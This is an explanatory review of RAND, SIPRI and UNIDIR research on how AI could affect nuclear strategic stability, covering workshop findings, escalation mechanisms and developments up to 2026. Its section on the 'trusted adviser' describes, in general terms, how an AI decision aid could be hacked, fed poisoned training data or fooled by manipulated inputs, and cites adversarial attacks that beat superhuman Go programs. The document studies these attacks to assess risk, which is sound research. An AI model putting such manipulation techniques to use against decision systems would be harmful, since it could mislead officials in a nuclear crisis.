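# Think-tank and UN research on AI and strategic stability, 2017 to 2021

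## The research programmes and the ideas they started from

Between 2017 and 2021, three research institutes, RAND, SIPRI and UNIDIR, published a series of studies on how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect the risk of war between states, especially nuclear war. The institutes had different readers and funders, but they shared an idea of AI typical of those years and a vocabulary from Cold War strategy.

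### The three institutes

RAND is an American non-profit research organisation that has worked on nuclear deterrence since the early Cold War. Its best-known paper on this subject, Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), is short and openly speculative. It draws on expert workshops RAND held in 2017 and examines whether AI would stabilise or destabilise the nuclear balance by 2040. RAND funded the work from gifts and operating income, as part of an initiative on the security problems of 2040, so no outside client seems to have set the question. RAND later also ran a war game.

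The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, studies armaments and arms control from open sources. Its work on AI in these years began with autonomy in weapons, in Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). A two-year project on machine learning and nuclear risk followed, with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The project produced three volumes of essays. The first, SIPRI (2019), covered the Euro-Atlantic region. The second, Saalman's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), gathered East Asian views, and the third, edited by Topychkanov, covered South Asia. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) ended the project with a synthesis, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, for officials in arms control, defence and foreign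 affairs, students and the general public. They thought the existing literature was small, abstract and too Western, which is why SIPRI held its workshops region by region.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous body within the United Nations, set up by the General Assembly in 1980 to serve the member states. UNIDIR had studied autonomy in weapons since 2013, mostly to support talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty against arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Those talks concern the conduct of war and the human role in it, and UNIDIR studied nuclear risk in a separate programme. Its technical studies and table-top exercises on autonomy therefore bear on escalation mostly indirectly. They provide evidence about how machines behave, but much weaker evidence about what a nuclear-armed government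 would do next. The exception is a 2018 study by Woodhams and Borrie, which examined armed drones and escalation directly.

UNIDIR depended mainly on earmarked funding. According to its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2018), it took in $3.18 million in 2017. The UN's regular budget supplied 9 per cent of that, and funders had earmarked 82 per cent of the institute's resources for particular projects. Germany gave $1.15 million, five nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Pakistan and Russia) gave about $300,000 between them, and the Carnegie Corporation gave $245,000. These accounts cover the whole institute and do not show who paid for the work on autonomy, but an institute that depends on earmarked grants will mostly study questions that funders are willing to pay for.

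The main publications, in order:

| Date | Institute | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | UNIDIR | Primers on defining autonomous weapons and on their interaction with cyber operations |
| November 2017 | SIPRI | Survey of autonomy in weapon systems |
| 2018 | RAND (Geist and Lohn) | Workshop-based paper on AI and nuclear war |
| 2018 | UNIDIR | Woodhams and Borrie on armed drones and escalation; primers on AI and on algorithmic bias |
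| May 2019 | SIPRI | Essays from the Euro-Atlantic region |
| October 2019 | SIPRI (Saalman) | Essays from East Asia |
| April 2020 | SIPRI (Topychkanov) | Essays from South Asia |
| June 2020 | SIPRI (Boulanin and colleagues) | Synthesis, with a survey of eight nuclear-armed states |
| 2020 | UNIDIR | Studies of robot swarms, of predictability in military AI and of arms control for military decision-making |
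| 2021 | UNIDIR | Study of data problems in autonomous systems; report on the table-top exercises |

### Stability and escalation

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their forces. It does not require trust and can last for decades between hostile governments. Geist and Lohn divide it into three forms, according to the length of time considered.

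First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack in peacetime without fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability holds when a crisis does not itself create pressure to strike first or to escalate, so that leaders in a confrontation like the one over Cuba in 1962 can take more time to decide. Arms-race stability, which concerns years and decades, holds when no state gains by building up its forces rapidly. Missile defence is the standard example of what undermines it. One side builds interceptors and the other adds missiles to get past them, which can happen even if the interceptors do not work.

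Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI recognise only crisis stability and arms-race stability, and they count every incentive to use nuclear weapons first under crisis stability. A surprise attack in peacetime therefore falls under crisis stability in SIPRI's work and under first-strike stability in RAND's.

All of this depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country with a missile submarine hidden at sea keeps that ability even if all its air bases and silos are destroyed. Counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, threatens second-strike capability. A counterforce tool meant for one enemy can also frighten others. Geist and Lohn observe that the United States wanted to track the mobile missiles of minor nuclear powers, and that Russia and China feared the same technology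 would eventually threaten their own.

The institutes worried less about deliberate escalation than about two other kinds, accidental and inadvertent. Accidental escalation comes from technical failure or unauthorized use. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported a nonexistent American attack. If the Soviet Union had fired back, the result would have been an accidental nuclear war. Inadvertent escalation comes from deliberate acts by people who did not intend or foresee it. For example, a navy hunting enemy submarines in a conventional war might sink one that carries nuclear missiles. Nobody ordered an attack on the enemy's nuclear deterrent, but the enemy has lost part of it and may decide to use the rest while it can.

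That example also involves entanglement, the overlap of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or command systems, so that an attack on one threatens the other. China and India, for example, were both adding dual-capable cruise missiles to their forces by 2020. An enemy that bombs a battery of these missiles to stop conventional strikes may also destroy nuclear weapons. Entanglement is most worrying in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects attack and orders nuclear use. A satellite picks up the heat of a launch, officers check the report, a leader decides, and a coded order goes out to the crews. Boulanin and colleagues include this entire chain, as well as intelligence and surveillance, in what they call nuclear weapon systems. Their phrase "AI in nuclear weapon systems" can therefore refer to software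 as far from the warhead as a program that sorts satellite pictures.

### Why the aims conflict

The three forms of stability conflict with one another, and automatic retaliation is the clearest case. It serves first-strike stability when a government fears an attack that kills its leaders before they can give an order. The surest deterrent to such an attack is a huge response that will come whatever happens to the leaders, because the attacker then has no hope that confusion or a loss of nerve will spare it.

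In a crisis, both sides move nuclear forces to send signals, which creates more activity that warning systems could mistake for an attack. Leaders then need above all to be able to wait. A system that retaliates without them removes that option, so a single false alarm could trigger a nuclear strike. Geist and Lohn call large automatic retaliation in these circumstances "a recipe for disaster". The strategist Herman Kahn had made much the same point around 1960 with his imaginary "doomsday machine", whose computer would detect an unacceptable enemy provocation and retaliate by itself. He meant it as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy.

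Launch under attack is a milder version of the problem. A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may plan to fire them while enemy warheads are still in the air. This makes its threat to retaliate more believable, but leaves it only a missile's flight time, some ten to thirty minutes, to check whether the warning is genuine.

Alliances also strain strategic stability. Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the Cold War, reckoned that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. The United States built up an enormous arsenal partly to provide that extra reassurance, and Soviet leaders suspected that it wanted the means for a first strike.

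Calling a use of AI "stabilising" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies the kind of stability. More reliable early warning, for instance, would make both surprise attacks and false alarms less likely. But Geist and Lohn add that an aggressor confident of predicting the other side's reactions might take risks it had previously avoided because of uncertainty.

### What "AI" meant at the time

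These studies are essentially about the AI of the 2010s. Geist and Lohn use the term informally for recent and expected advances in computing, and leave out techniques long in service. SIPRI's researchers noticed the same habit in public debate, where people stop calling a program AI once they are used to it. Whether a given missile or radar "uses AI" can therefore depend on when the question is asked.

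Advances in deep learning prompted this research. A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple calculating units. It learns its settings from large numbers of examples, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. By the mid-2010s such networks had become very good at recognising objects in images, which suggested to strategists that machines could search satellite and radar data for missile launchers.

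Game-playing programs also raised the possibility of machines that could advise commanders. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion at the board game Go by combining deep networks with an older technique, searching the tree of possible moves. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 a system might play at least parts of a war game better than any human. They also expected that commanders who had seen this would rate its suggestions at least as highly as their staff's, though skill in a game would not justify such trust in a nuclear crisis.

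The research also covered autonomous vehicles. SIPRI used "autonomy" to mean a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input by responding to its environment. The examples ranged from self-driving cars to Russia's planned nuclear-armed underwater drone, which would have to steer itself because radio signals would hardly reach it.

Boulanin and colleagues made clear that the AI they were describing was narrow, meaning software built for one kind of task and brittle outside the conditions it was designed for. A learning system finds statistical relationships in past data, and its designers often cannot tell what it has learned. They cite experiments in which changes invisible to the human eye made a program mislabel a picture, and others in which a program identified a familiar object, with over 99 per cent confidence, in an image no person could make out. They considered human-level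 general AI to be science fiction for the foreseeable future.

General-purpose language models came into wide use only after this work, so parts of it have dated. In the SIPRI synthesis, language processing means translation, speech recognition and assistants such as Siri. The technology the studies describe for finding missiles in sensor data is still recognisable, but their machine adviser is further from present practice. It was a specialised system that would learn from simulations and war games, because there has never been a nuclear exchange to supply real data, whereas an officer today could type a question to a chatbot.

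### The scholarship behind the programmes

SIPRI's researchers named only a handful of earlier studies as notable, and two of these, both articles from 2017, matter most here. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argued that weapons able to select and attack targets without further human intervention would spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises more dangerous. Their argument rests mainly on speed. A machine that need not wait for an operator beats one that must, so each side has reason to remove the human once it suspects the other of doing so. Export controls would do little to stop the spread, because the weapons can use cheap commercial parts. Altmann and Sauer could point to Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, who had conceded in 2016 that American restraint might not survive a competitor "more willing to delegate authority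 to machines". Otherwise they reasoned from Cold War experience and the trend in drones, since by their own account no such weapons were yet operational. Both men belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favoured a critical stance towards these weapons.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, gave AI a smaller role. States have protected their nuclear forces by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Lieber and Press argued that accurate weapons now defeat hardening, better sensors defeat concealment, and arms reductions have reduced the number of targets. Their policy brief for the journal, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists AI as one of several advances that compound the effect. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues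 (2019), in *Correspondence*, debated in the same journal whether the claim of a new era was correct. RAND and SIPRI took up the concern about survivability but looked for remedies in agreed limits and confidence-building.

### Six mechanisms of escalation

Together, these studies suggest six ways in which AI might start or worsen a conflict. Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, so each of the six should be read as acting on an existing dispute.

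1. Fear for retaliatory forces. A government comes to believe that a rival's AI could help to find and destroy its missiles, and it raises alert levels, automates launch or builds more weapons. The belief is enough; the rival need not have fielded anything.
2. Bad machine advice. A decision-support system, meaning software that gives a human decision-maker analysis or advice without acting itself, misjudges the situation, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking) carries the mistake into policy.
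3. Loss of decision time. Faster weapons and faster analysis on one side leave the other with less time to check a warning or consult, and with more reason to hand decisions to machines of its own.
4. Failure or deception of the machine. A system breaks down in conditions unlike those of its training, or an enemy deceives it through its training data or its inputs, which is adversarial manipulation. An enemy that merely thinks it can fool a warning system may also be tempted to strike.
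5. Unplanned interaction between autonomous systems. Machines on opposing sides react to each other in ways that neither side's designers foresaw, and the exchange outruns any human attempt to stop it.
6. A lower threshold for using force. With no crew at risk, a government sends an unmanned system where it would not have sent a pilot, or shoots one down where it would have spared a manned aircraft, and a confrontation begins that caution would otherwise have prevented.

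## RAND's expert workshops of 2017

Geist and Lohn's RAND paper deals mainly with three of the six mechanisms: fear for retaliatory forces, bad machine advice and deception of the machine. Its evidence came mostly from discussions at three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 with nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials.

### The three workshops

| Workshop | Participants | Task |
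|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica, 1 May | 16, many of them RAND researchers in nuclear or AI-related fields | Imagine future confrontations and the uses of AI that nuclear states might want in them |
| San Francisco, 25 May | 19: seven from AI, five from national security, three from both, four from neither | Debate missile tracking, machine advice and arms control |
| Arlington, Virginia, 9 June | 15: eight on nuclear issues, five on AI (mostly AI policy), two on military acquisition | Suggest how policymakers should respond |

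The Santa Monica workshop started from the premise that world politics in 2040 is easier to foresee than AI in 2040. RAND therefore gave the group political scenarios in which conflict between nuclear powers had sharpened. Geist and Lohn describe four:

- New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, collapses, and Russia gains a significant advantage by the early 2030s.
- China gradually builds up its arsenal until it matches those of the United States and Russia.
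- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and it works.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China and devastates the region.

The participants filled in each side's missiles, sensors and command networks, then looked for places where AI would be useful. They assumed that the weapons would resemble those already in development, because armed forces buy slowly while AI can improve quickly. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would make a future standoff less stable, but they also held that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. The scenarios may partly explain their pessimism about standoffs, since people who spend a day on standoffs will mostly find ways for them to go wrong. Geist and Lohn mention no scenario in which relations had improved.

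The participants in San Francisco included prominent AI researchers and nuclear-weapon experts from the national laboratories, and they split into smaller groups. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed. It included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes and another learns to detect them. This group thought an adversary could fool most machine-learning systems, so states could hide their launchers by deceiving the system searching for them.

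In Arlington, RAND put the tracking problem to people from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms-control bureau, among others. They suggested attacking the sensors and communications that feed the AI rather than the AI itself. They reached no consensus on whether deception would work, possibly because most of them did not know the technique. Two groups in San Francisco gave opposite answers to that question, which was the project's central technical one, so the result evidently depended a good deal on who was in each group.

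Participants agreed more about arms control. Those in San Francisco thought AI was too unlike nuclear technology for non-proliferation rules to apply. Some of the AI researchers thought the small number of factories that make graphics processors might make control possible, but many others doubted it. One subgroup in Arlington suggested that an AI system could serve as the arms-control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input. Most Arlington participants doubted that states could or should limit AI itself, and many thought limits were impossible or would require measures as extreme as interning AI researchers. Lin (2025), a security scholar at Stanford, similarly expects no international agreement to limit AI in nuclear weapons, because compliance would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections.

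### Four futures and three camps

Geist and Lohn sorted the workshop participants' views by how far AI would advance and by what that advance would mean for nuclear weapons.

RAND's paper on the workshops describes four possible futures for AI. In the superintelligence future, machines far surpass people and either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity. In a limited breakout, AI improves suddenly (for example, a program rewrites itself until it reaches the limits of its hardware) but remains worse than people at some things. With continuous incremental progress, AI reaches much the same level in small steps. In the plateau future, progress stops once current techniques mature.

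The paper concentrates on limited breakout and incremental progress, which Geist and Lohn consider practically indistinguishable for nuclear purposes by 2040. They set aside superintelligence because it would make nuclear strategy trivial, and a plateau in AI progress because it would change little. The case for ignoring a plateau is weak because, as they point out, AI might level off only after considerable progress, and most of the same problems would then arise.

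The three camps disagree about what a capable but fallible AI would do to the nuclear balance.

"Complacents", who tended to be technologists, expected little change beyond better efficiency and transparency. They argued that even by 2040, no program could get enough data to find hidden missiles or reliably tell a real launcher from a decoy. They also thought that judging whether to escalate requires so much general understanding that a machine that did it better than people would already outperform them at almost everything.

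"Alarmists" thought AI would upset the balance, and some would not trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. A few had worked on earlier attempts to automate related tasks, and remembered that those programs were inept and could not consider the emotional and ethical sides of a decision. The Alarmists answered the Complacents' technical doubts by arguing that a system for tracking missiles only has to look effective to push a rival towards striking first or building more weapons.

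"Subversionists" focused on how easily an adversary can deceive machine learning, which could lead them to see AI as either stabilising or destabilising. A state that knows how to fool the enemy's tracking system can trust its missiles to survive, but one that thinks it can fool the enemy's warning system may decide that a first strike would succeed.

Geist and Lohn do not say how many participants belonged to each camp, but they warn that the Complacents may have been under-represented, because the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. They found disagreement among AI experts and among nuclear strategists, as well as between the two professions. *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, a popular account of the project published by the World Economic Forum, describes a simpler division between sceptical AI experts and worried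 nuclear strategists, with a few optimists in neither camp.

The Alarmists' argument about appearances is the most durable in the paper because it does not depend on a forecast about technology. Geist and Lohn add that a nearly effective tracking system might be more dangerous than one that works. They do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that the threatened side would still have missiles to fire and a motive to fire them early. The state that owns the system may also not want to reassure its rival, since a rival that fears a disarming strike is easier to coerce.

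As evidence that such fear already existed, they point to a debate in the Russian military press about the vulnerability of Russia's missiles. They cite only one article from that debate, and its title calls the idea of a non-nuclear disarming strike dubious, so Russian opinion seems to have been divided. The debate is also weak evidence of what Russian leaders would do in a crisis.

### The trusted adviser

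In the paper's most original argument, Geist and Lohn worried that people would come to rely on the advice of a machine that controlled no weapons. They thought the United States was unlikely to automate its launchers directly, and apart from the Soviet Perimetr system, they found little official interest in such automation during the Cold War.

It begins with success in games. After Go, DeepMind turned to StarCraft, a computer game with supply lines, infrastructure and a range of moves that is hard to write down. Geist and Lohn expected similar success in military exercises to win commanders' trust. Everyday life adds to this trust, since people already let software choose their route, arrange their meetings and answer simple emails. Some participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others expected to grow comfortable with the idea.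 The difference seemed to be one of age, which matters because the younger group will be in charge by 2040. (Geist and Lohn offer this only as an anecdotal impression.)

Next, the AI's advice begins to influence real decisions. This doesn't require a single authorisation, because staffs already use simulations and data analysis to inform their superiors, who would give more weight to a better program. Geist and Lohn thought it almost certain that AI would eventually become more prominent in decisions about going to war, escalating and even launching nuclear weapons.

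Then the advice turns out to be wrong. They give four ways in which this could happen:

- **Missing data.** With no real nuclear exchange to learn from, the program depends on simulations and exercises. Geist and Lohn note, fairly, that human advisers have the same problem.
- **Hacking.** An intruder alters the data going in, the answer coming out, or the answer on its way to the screen.
- **Poisoned training data.** An insider or a hacker swaps the data, or someone plants false examples in public sources. A rival could also do it without touching a computer, by behaving in ways that set false precedents. It might repeatedly disperse its missiles and then bring them home, for instance, until the system learned that dispersal means nothing.
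- **Manipulated inputs.** The attacker feeds a finished system something that makes it reach the wrong conclusion. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018), Lohn and Geist give the example of how someone paints a vehicle before it is photographed. To fool a nuclear adviser, a state might have to move forces in a particular pattern or release statements in a particular order.

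They admit that manipulating the inputs would be harder here than with pictures, because the attacker may not know what information the system uses or what conclusions it can reach. But the attacker would not need access to the system itself.

The nuclear case differs from navigation or scheduling because an enemy wants the machine to fail. In a nuclear crisis, the enemy has reason to look for a pattern of launches and trajectories that the system will classify as safe during an attack. Testing can rule this out only if the testers think of every trick the enemy might try, which Geist and Lohn consider impossibly difficult, though all military systems face the same problem.

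Later experiments with Go support the Subversionists here. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The new program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games by causing KataGo to make serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it unaided.

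Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three ways of repairing the weakness. First, they included examples of the attack in KataGo's training. The resulting versions no longer lost to the original attacker, but after some retraining the attacker won up to 92 per cent of games. Next, they ran nine rounds of alternately improving the attacker and defender. A new attacker still won 81 per cent of games against the final defender, with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. Changing the type of neural network did not help either. Giving the defender more time to search for moves reduced its losses but did not eliminate them.

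This is good evidence against trusting an AI because it succeeds at games. KataGo would have passed any ordinary test of skill, and its blunders appeared only when an opponent searched for them. It is weaker evidence about nuclear crises, because the attackers could practise against a copy of the program for as long as they liked. A government could not practise against its rival's secret AI adviser unless it stole a copy or the rival handed one over.

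### When AI might stabilise

Geist and Lohn suggest that a state using an AI system to advise it on escalation could share the algorithm with its adversary, so that each side knew how the other would read its actions. They call this "radical transparency" and present it as highly optimistic. The adversary might use its knowledge to go up to the edge of what the system would tolerate, or look for ways to subvert it. They answer with an old rule of cryptography, that designers should assume the enemy will obtain the system and make it secure anyway. If the system had to meet that standard before anyone used it, sharing it would add little danger and might make miscalculation nearly impossible.

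The Go experiments are strong evidence against this proposal. Tseng and colleagues' attackers beat the program without access to its internals. They only needed to run it on positions they chose, and an adversary with a shared algorithm could do at least that. Three serious attempts failed to secure a Go program against such attacks, so an adviser on nuclear escalation is unlikely to be secure against them soon.

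Better intelligence could promote stability in a more conventional way. It would reduce false alarms, make a secret attack harder to prepare, and let allies see for themselves that they were safe. The United States might then need fewer weapons to reassure them, which would also reassure its adversaries. Geist and Lohn say this would work only if all sides had equally good systems, their intentions were really benign, and officials' confidence in the systems was justified. Rivals that met all three conditions would already have a fairly stable relationship.

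Workshop participants also agreed that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking missiles or advising on escalation. The system makes more errors at first, and neither its owners nor their rivals understand its limits. With time it improves, or at least people learn where it fails, and eventually it may make fewer mistakes than the humans it assists. If this risky period falls in peacetime, it may end before a crisis tests the system.

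The idea is sensible, but the participants had no data on earlier military systems to support it. It also assumes that a system stays in service long enough for people to learn its faults. A military that replaces its software with a new model every year or two would keep returning to the dangerous period.

### What the workshops can and cannot establish

The workshops filled fifty places, but possibly with fewer than fifty people, because Geist and Lohn do not say whether anyone attended more than once. RAND chose the guests, and many of those in Santa Monica were its own researchers. The participants remain anonymous under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not say who said it. Anonymity may have made officials franker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the participants' expertise or inviting a comparable group to see whether it reaches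 the same view.

Geist and Lohn report no votes or probabilities. Their main finding is that participants "appeared to agree" that advanced AI could severely compromise strategic stability, but not on how or why. This is a weak claim, since they agreed only that AI "could" raise the risk of war. Their reasons also partly conflict, so they support the conclusion less well than several compatible reasons would. If the Subversionists are right that a state can hide its missiles by deceiving the enemy's AI, then the danger from actual tracking shrinks and only the danger from mistaken belief remains.

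*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey from the same month, asked machine-learning researchers for dates and probabilities. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and expected it to write high-school essays by 2026. Chatbots were writing passable essays several years before that, so the forecast was measurably too cautious. The RAND workshops cannot be scored in this way because they did not record forecasts of this kind.

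The workshops were useful for finding mechanisms and disagreements, but they could not show how likely those mechanisms were to operate. They showed that the argument about missile tracking depends on how well deception works, which is an engineering question, and that the argument about advisers depends partly on the psychology of how people respond to machines.

Later studies have not settled the direction of the effect either. The State Department's arms-control bureau, which had sent people to Arlington, later commissioned CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), which concluded that AI could increase or decrease nuclear risk. Expert meetings are also still used. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists convened a roundtable of technical and policy experts, which it describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Geist's later work includes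 ROMANCER, a formal model for assessing escalation risk in a nuclear crisis, which RAND published in 2025.

### The forecast against events to 2026

Some of what Geist and Lohn expected by 2040 had arrived by 2026. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, software and human staff drew up plans for attacking a set of targets. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the software in DASH-2 produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's plans would not have worked.

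The results of DASH-3 were more impressive. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent for people, who took around 19 minutes. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one program made fewer errors than the humans. The percentages are the Air Force's own and compare its best software with typical human performance. Even so, the results are close to the success in exercises that was supposed to lead commanders to trust a machine.

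The US military now also uses AI advice in operations. According to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), it has integrated Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, into its Maven Smart System, where the model helps to analyse intelligence and rank potential targets. Geist and Lohn had pictured a specialised system that learned from war games, but Claude learned mostly from text and was not chosen for its skill at war games. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning, an agent built on a language model won between 5 and 65 per cent of its war games, depending on the scenario. Models have improved since, but the military evidently did not wait for superhuman play before adopting one.

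The first developments the argument predicted have therefore arrived well ahead of schedule in conventional operations. The Complacents look wrong about planning, where machines proved useful sooner than they expected, but they could still be right about nuclear escalation. None of these examples involves advice on nuclear use, and guessing what a frightened government will do next has no checkable answer, unlike matching aircraft to targets.

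Geist's emphasis has shifted towards deception. In a 2023 KBIA radio interview about his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, he called AI's potential for deception the key development to worry about and described his outlook as tempered optimism. The book argues that more data and faster computers will not make the battlefield transparent. According to Lin's review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), it also argues that states will adapt their forces to stay hidden. This is the stabilising form of the Subversionist position, and it makes the fear of missile tracking look less justified than it did in 2018, though a government could still hold that fear.

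### The paper and its press coverage

Geist and Lohn end their paper with a caveat: "we cannot predict which—if any—of these scenarios will come to pass". A RAND brochure of March 2018, *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*, has a similar caveat, but RAND's press release, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), omits it. The press release also gets the paper's title wrong, turning a question about how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war into one about whether AI will increase it.

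Newspapers went further than the release, which calls AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely. Fox News published *Doomsday AI machines could lead to nuclear war, think tank paper warns* (Miles, 2018). City AM's *AI could cause a nuclear war by 2040* attributes to RAND a warning that computers might end humanity by "mistake or malice", but the World Economic Forum article uses those words to describe a fear that goes back to the early Cold War. Headlines also presented 2040 as the date of a war, when it was only the horizon of RAND's programme.

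Some press accounts changed RAND's argument. Army Technology reported that AI "fundamentally removes" mutual assured destruction, whereas Geist and Lohn say that AI could undermine it in an extreme case. RAND had said that states might seek the ability to strike first for bargaining leverage, without meaning to use it. In *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*, Browne described states as tempted to launch a pre-emptive strike for bargaining power even if they had no intention of attacking, which is contradictory.

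Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) explains the tracking argument well, but closes by suggesting that fake news and AI together might cause World War III. Gizmodo's *AI Could Dramatically Increase Risk of Nuclear War by 2040* is one of the fuller reports, with one of the stronger headlines. The Gizmodo Australia version gives the RAND paper's own conclusion at the end, including the possibility that AI would make nuclear war less likely.

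## SIPRI's regional workshops and essays

RAND held all three of its workshops in the United States and left open whether one account of AI and escalation could apply to every pair of nuclear-armed states. SIPRI's researchers expected AI's effect on escalation to vary from one rivalry to another, so they put much the same question as RAND to specialists in Europe, China and Sri Lanka.

### Four workshops and three volumes

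The Euro-Atlantic workshop met in Stockholm on 22–23 May 2018. SIPRI ran the East Asian workshop in Beijing on 6–7 September jointly with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute linked to the Chinese state. The South Asian workshop met in Colombo in February 2019, and a further workshop in New York brought the regions together. Participants included AI specialists, scholars of nuclear strategy and regional security, and arms-control practitioners. Those in Beijing heard panel talks and then built crisis scenarios in small groups.

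Many of the essays are expanded workshop talks. The Euro-Atlantic volume has 14 expert contributors, including John Borrie of UNIDIR and Frank Sauer, who co-wrote the 2017 article on autonomous weapons and stability. Saalman's East Asian volume has 13. SIPRI's own staff wrote a good part of the series. Saalman wrote four chapters of her volume, including the one on unmanned craft in China. She, Boulanin and Topychkanov each edited a volume and then co-wrote the synthesis. Agreement between the essays and the synthesis is weaker confirmation than it looks, since some of the same people wrote both.

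Participants and authors came from 18 countries and Taiwan. None came from North Korea, although workshop participants repeatedly named it as a state likely to adopt dangerous systems too early.

### Does the region make a difference?

Boulanin and colleagues initially hypothesized that the effect of military AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk would differ by region. They expected it to depend on geography, political tension, the size and quality of each side's nuclear and conventional forces, how fast each side adopts technology, how evenly matched the rivals are, and how mature their strategic relationship is.

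In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, from the Euro-Atlantic volume, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a state that doubts its nuclear arsenal is good enough may decide an autonomous nuclear weapon is worth the danger. Russia is the obvious candidate, because it feels behind the United States in conventional weapons and missile defence. Topychkanov's essay in the same volume, *Autonomy in Russian Nuclear Forces*, shows why Russia's intentions are hard to read. Its leaders have said they value human control over nuclear command, yet they are developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy worried instead that AI could end the assumption that missile submarines are safe from a first strike.

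Three essays in Saalman's East Asian volume cover similar topics. Li's essay on weaponization and arms control discusses conventional attacks on nuclear forces and the threat to submarines. Cai's essay, the longest in the book, extends the subject to "complex strategic stability" and has separate tables on nuclear weapons, conventional forces, risky behaviour and "psychological anxiety". Fei Su, writing on the Korean peninsula, sees insecurity as a reason for some states to put nuclear weapons on unmanned craft.

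Boulanin and colleagues cite Sial's essay on South Asia, along with essays by Horowitz and Saalman, to support the claim that insecure states may value such weapons as a deterrent more than they fear the risks. Essays from three regions therefore describe the same mechanism, though the regions differ in which state feels insecure and how close its weapons are to launch.

This comparison supports only a modest form of the hypothesis. Pairs of rivals seem to matter more than regions, and the United States belongs to the most important pair in both the Euro-Atlantic and East Asia. The list of factors is also so long that some difference between any two regions was almost certain. The synthesis ends with a more specific claim, that AI is destabilizing where it widens a gap between rivals and may be stabilizing where they are already evenly matched. That claim is testable, but the essays contain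 no case of evenly matched rivals becoming safer because of AI.

Trust in machines varied between the volumes. The main worry in the Euro-Atlantic volume was that armed forces would overlook how brittle machine learning is. Saalman reports that East Asian experts were more inclined to stress that machines could apply objective criteria, avoid human error and react faster. These advantages appealed most to countries with weak early-warning systems and small arsenals, which saw AI as an equalizer but also feared that stronger states would use it to entrench their lead.

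The essays are good evidence of how specialists in each country argue, but much poorer evidence of what governments privately believe. An expert who warns in Beijing that American AI could end China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first may be reporting a real debate or trying to discourage an American programme. A Pakistani participant thought Pakistan would be the side to escalate in a serious crisis with India, but Pakistan's deterrent depends on others believing that. The essays also cannot show how often the dangers they describe would occur.

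### Five stabilizing uses

Boulanin and colleagues list five ways in which AI could make nuclear-armed states more secure:

1. Early warning and surveillance would become faster and more reliable, so leaders would know more about a suspected attack before they had to decide.
2. Software would help to protect nuclear weapons and command networks from cyberattack and physical attack, and would predict which parts were about to fail.
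3. New delivery systems, such as hypersonic weapons and unmanned submarines, would be harder to destroy.
4. Leaders could rehearse crises in better simulations and war games. SIPRI's example is SIGNAL, an online game from the University of California, Berkeley, whose designers track how players behave when they have different weapons, including low-yield nuclear ones.
5. Inspectors could check arms-control agreements more easily. Image recognition would let more countries and private groups search satellite pictures for violations, and machine learning could improve the seismic monitoring that detects nuclear tests.

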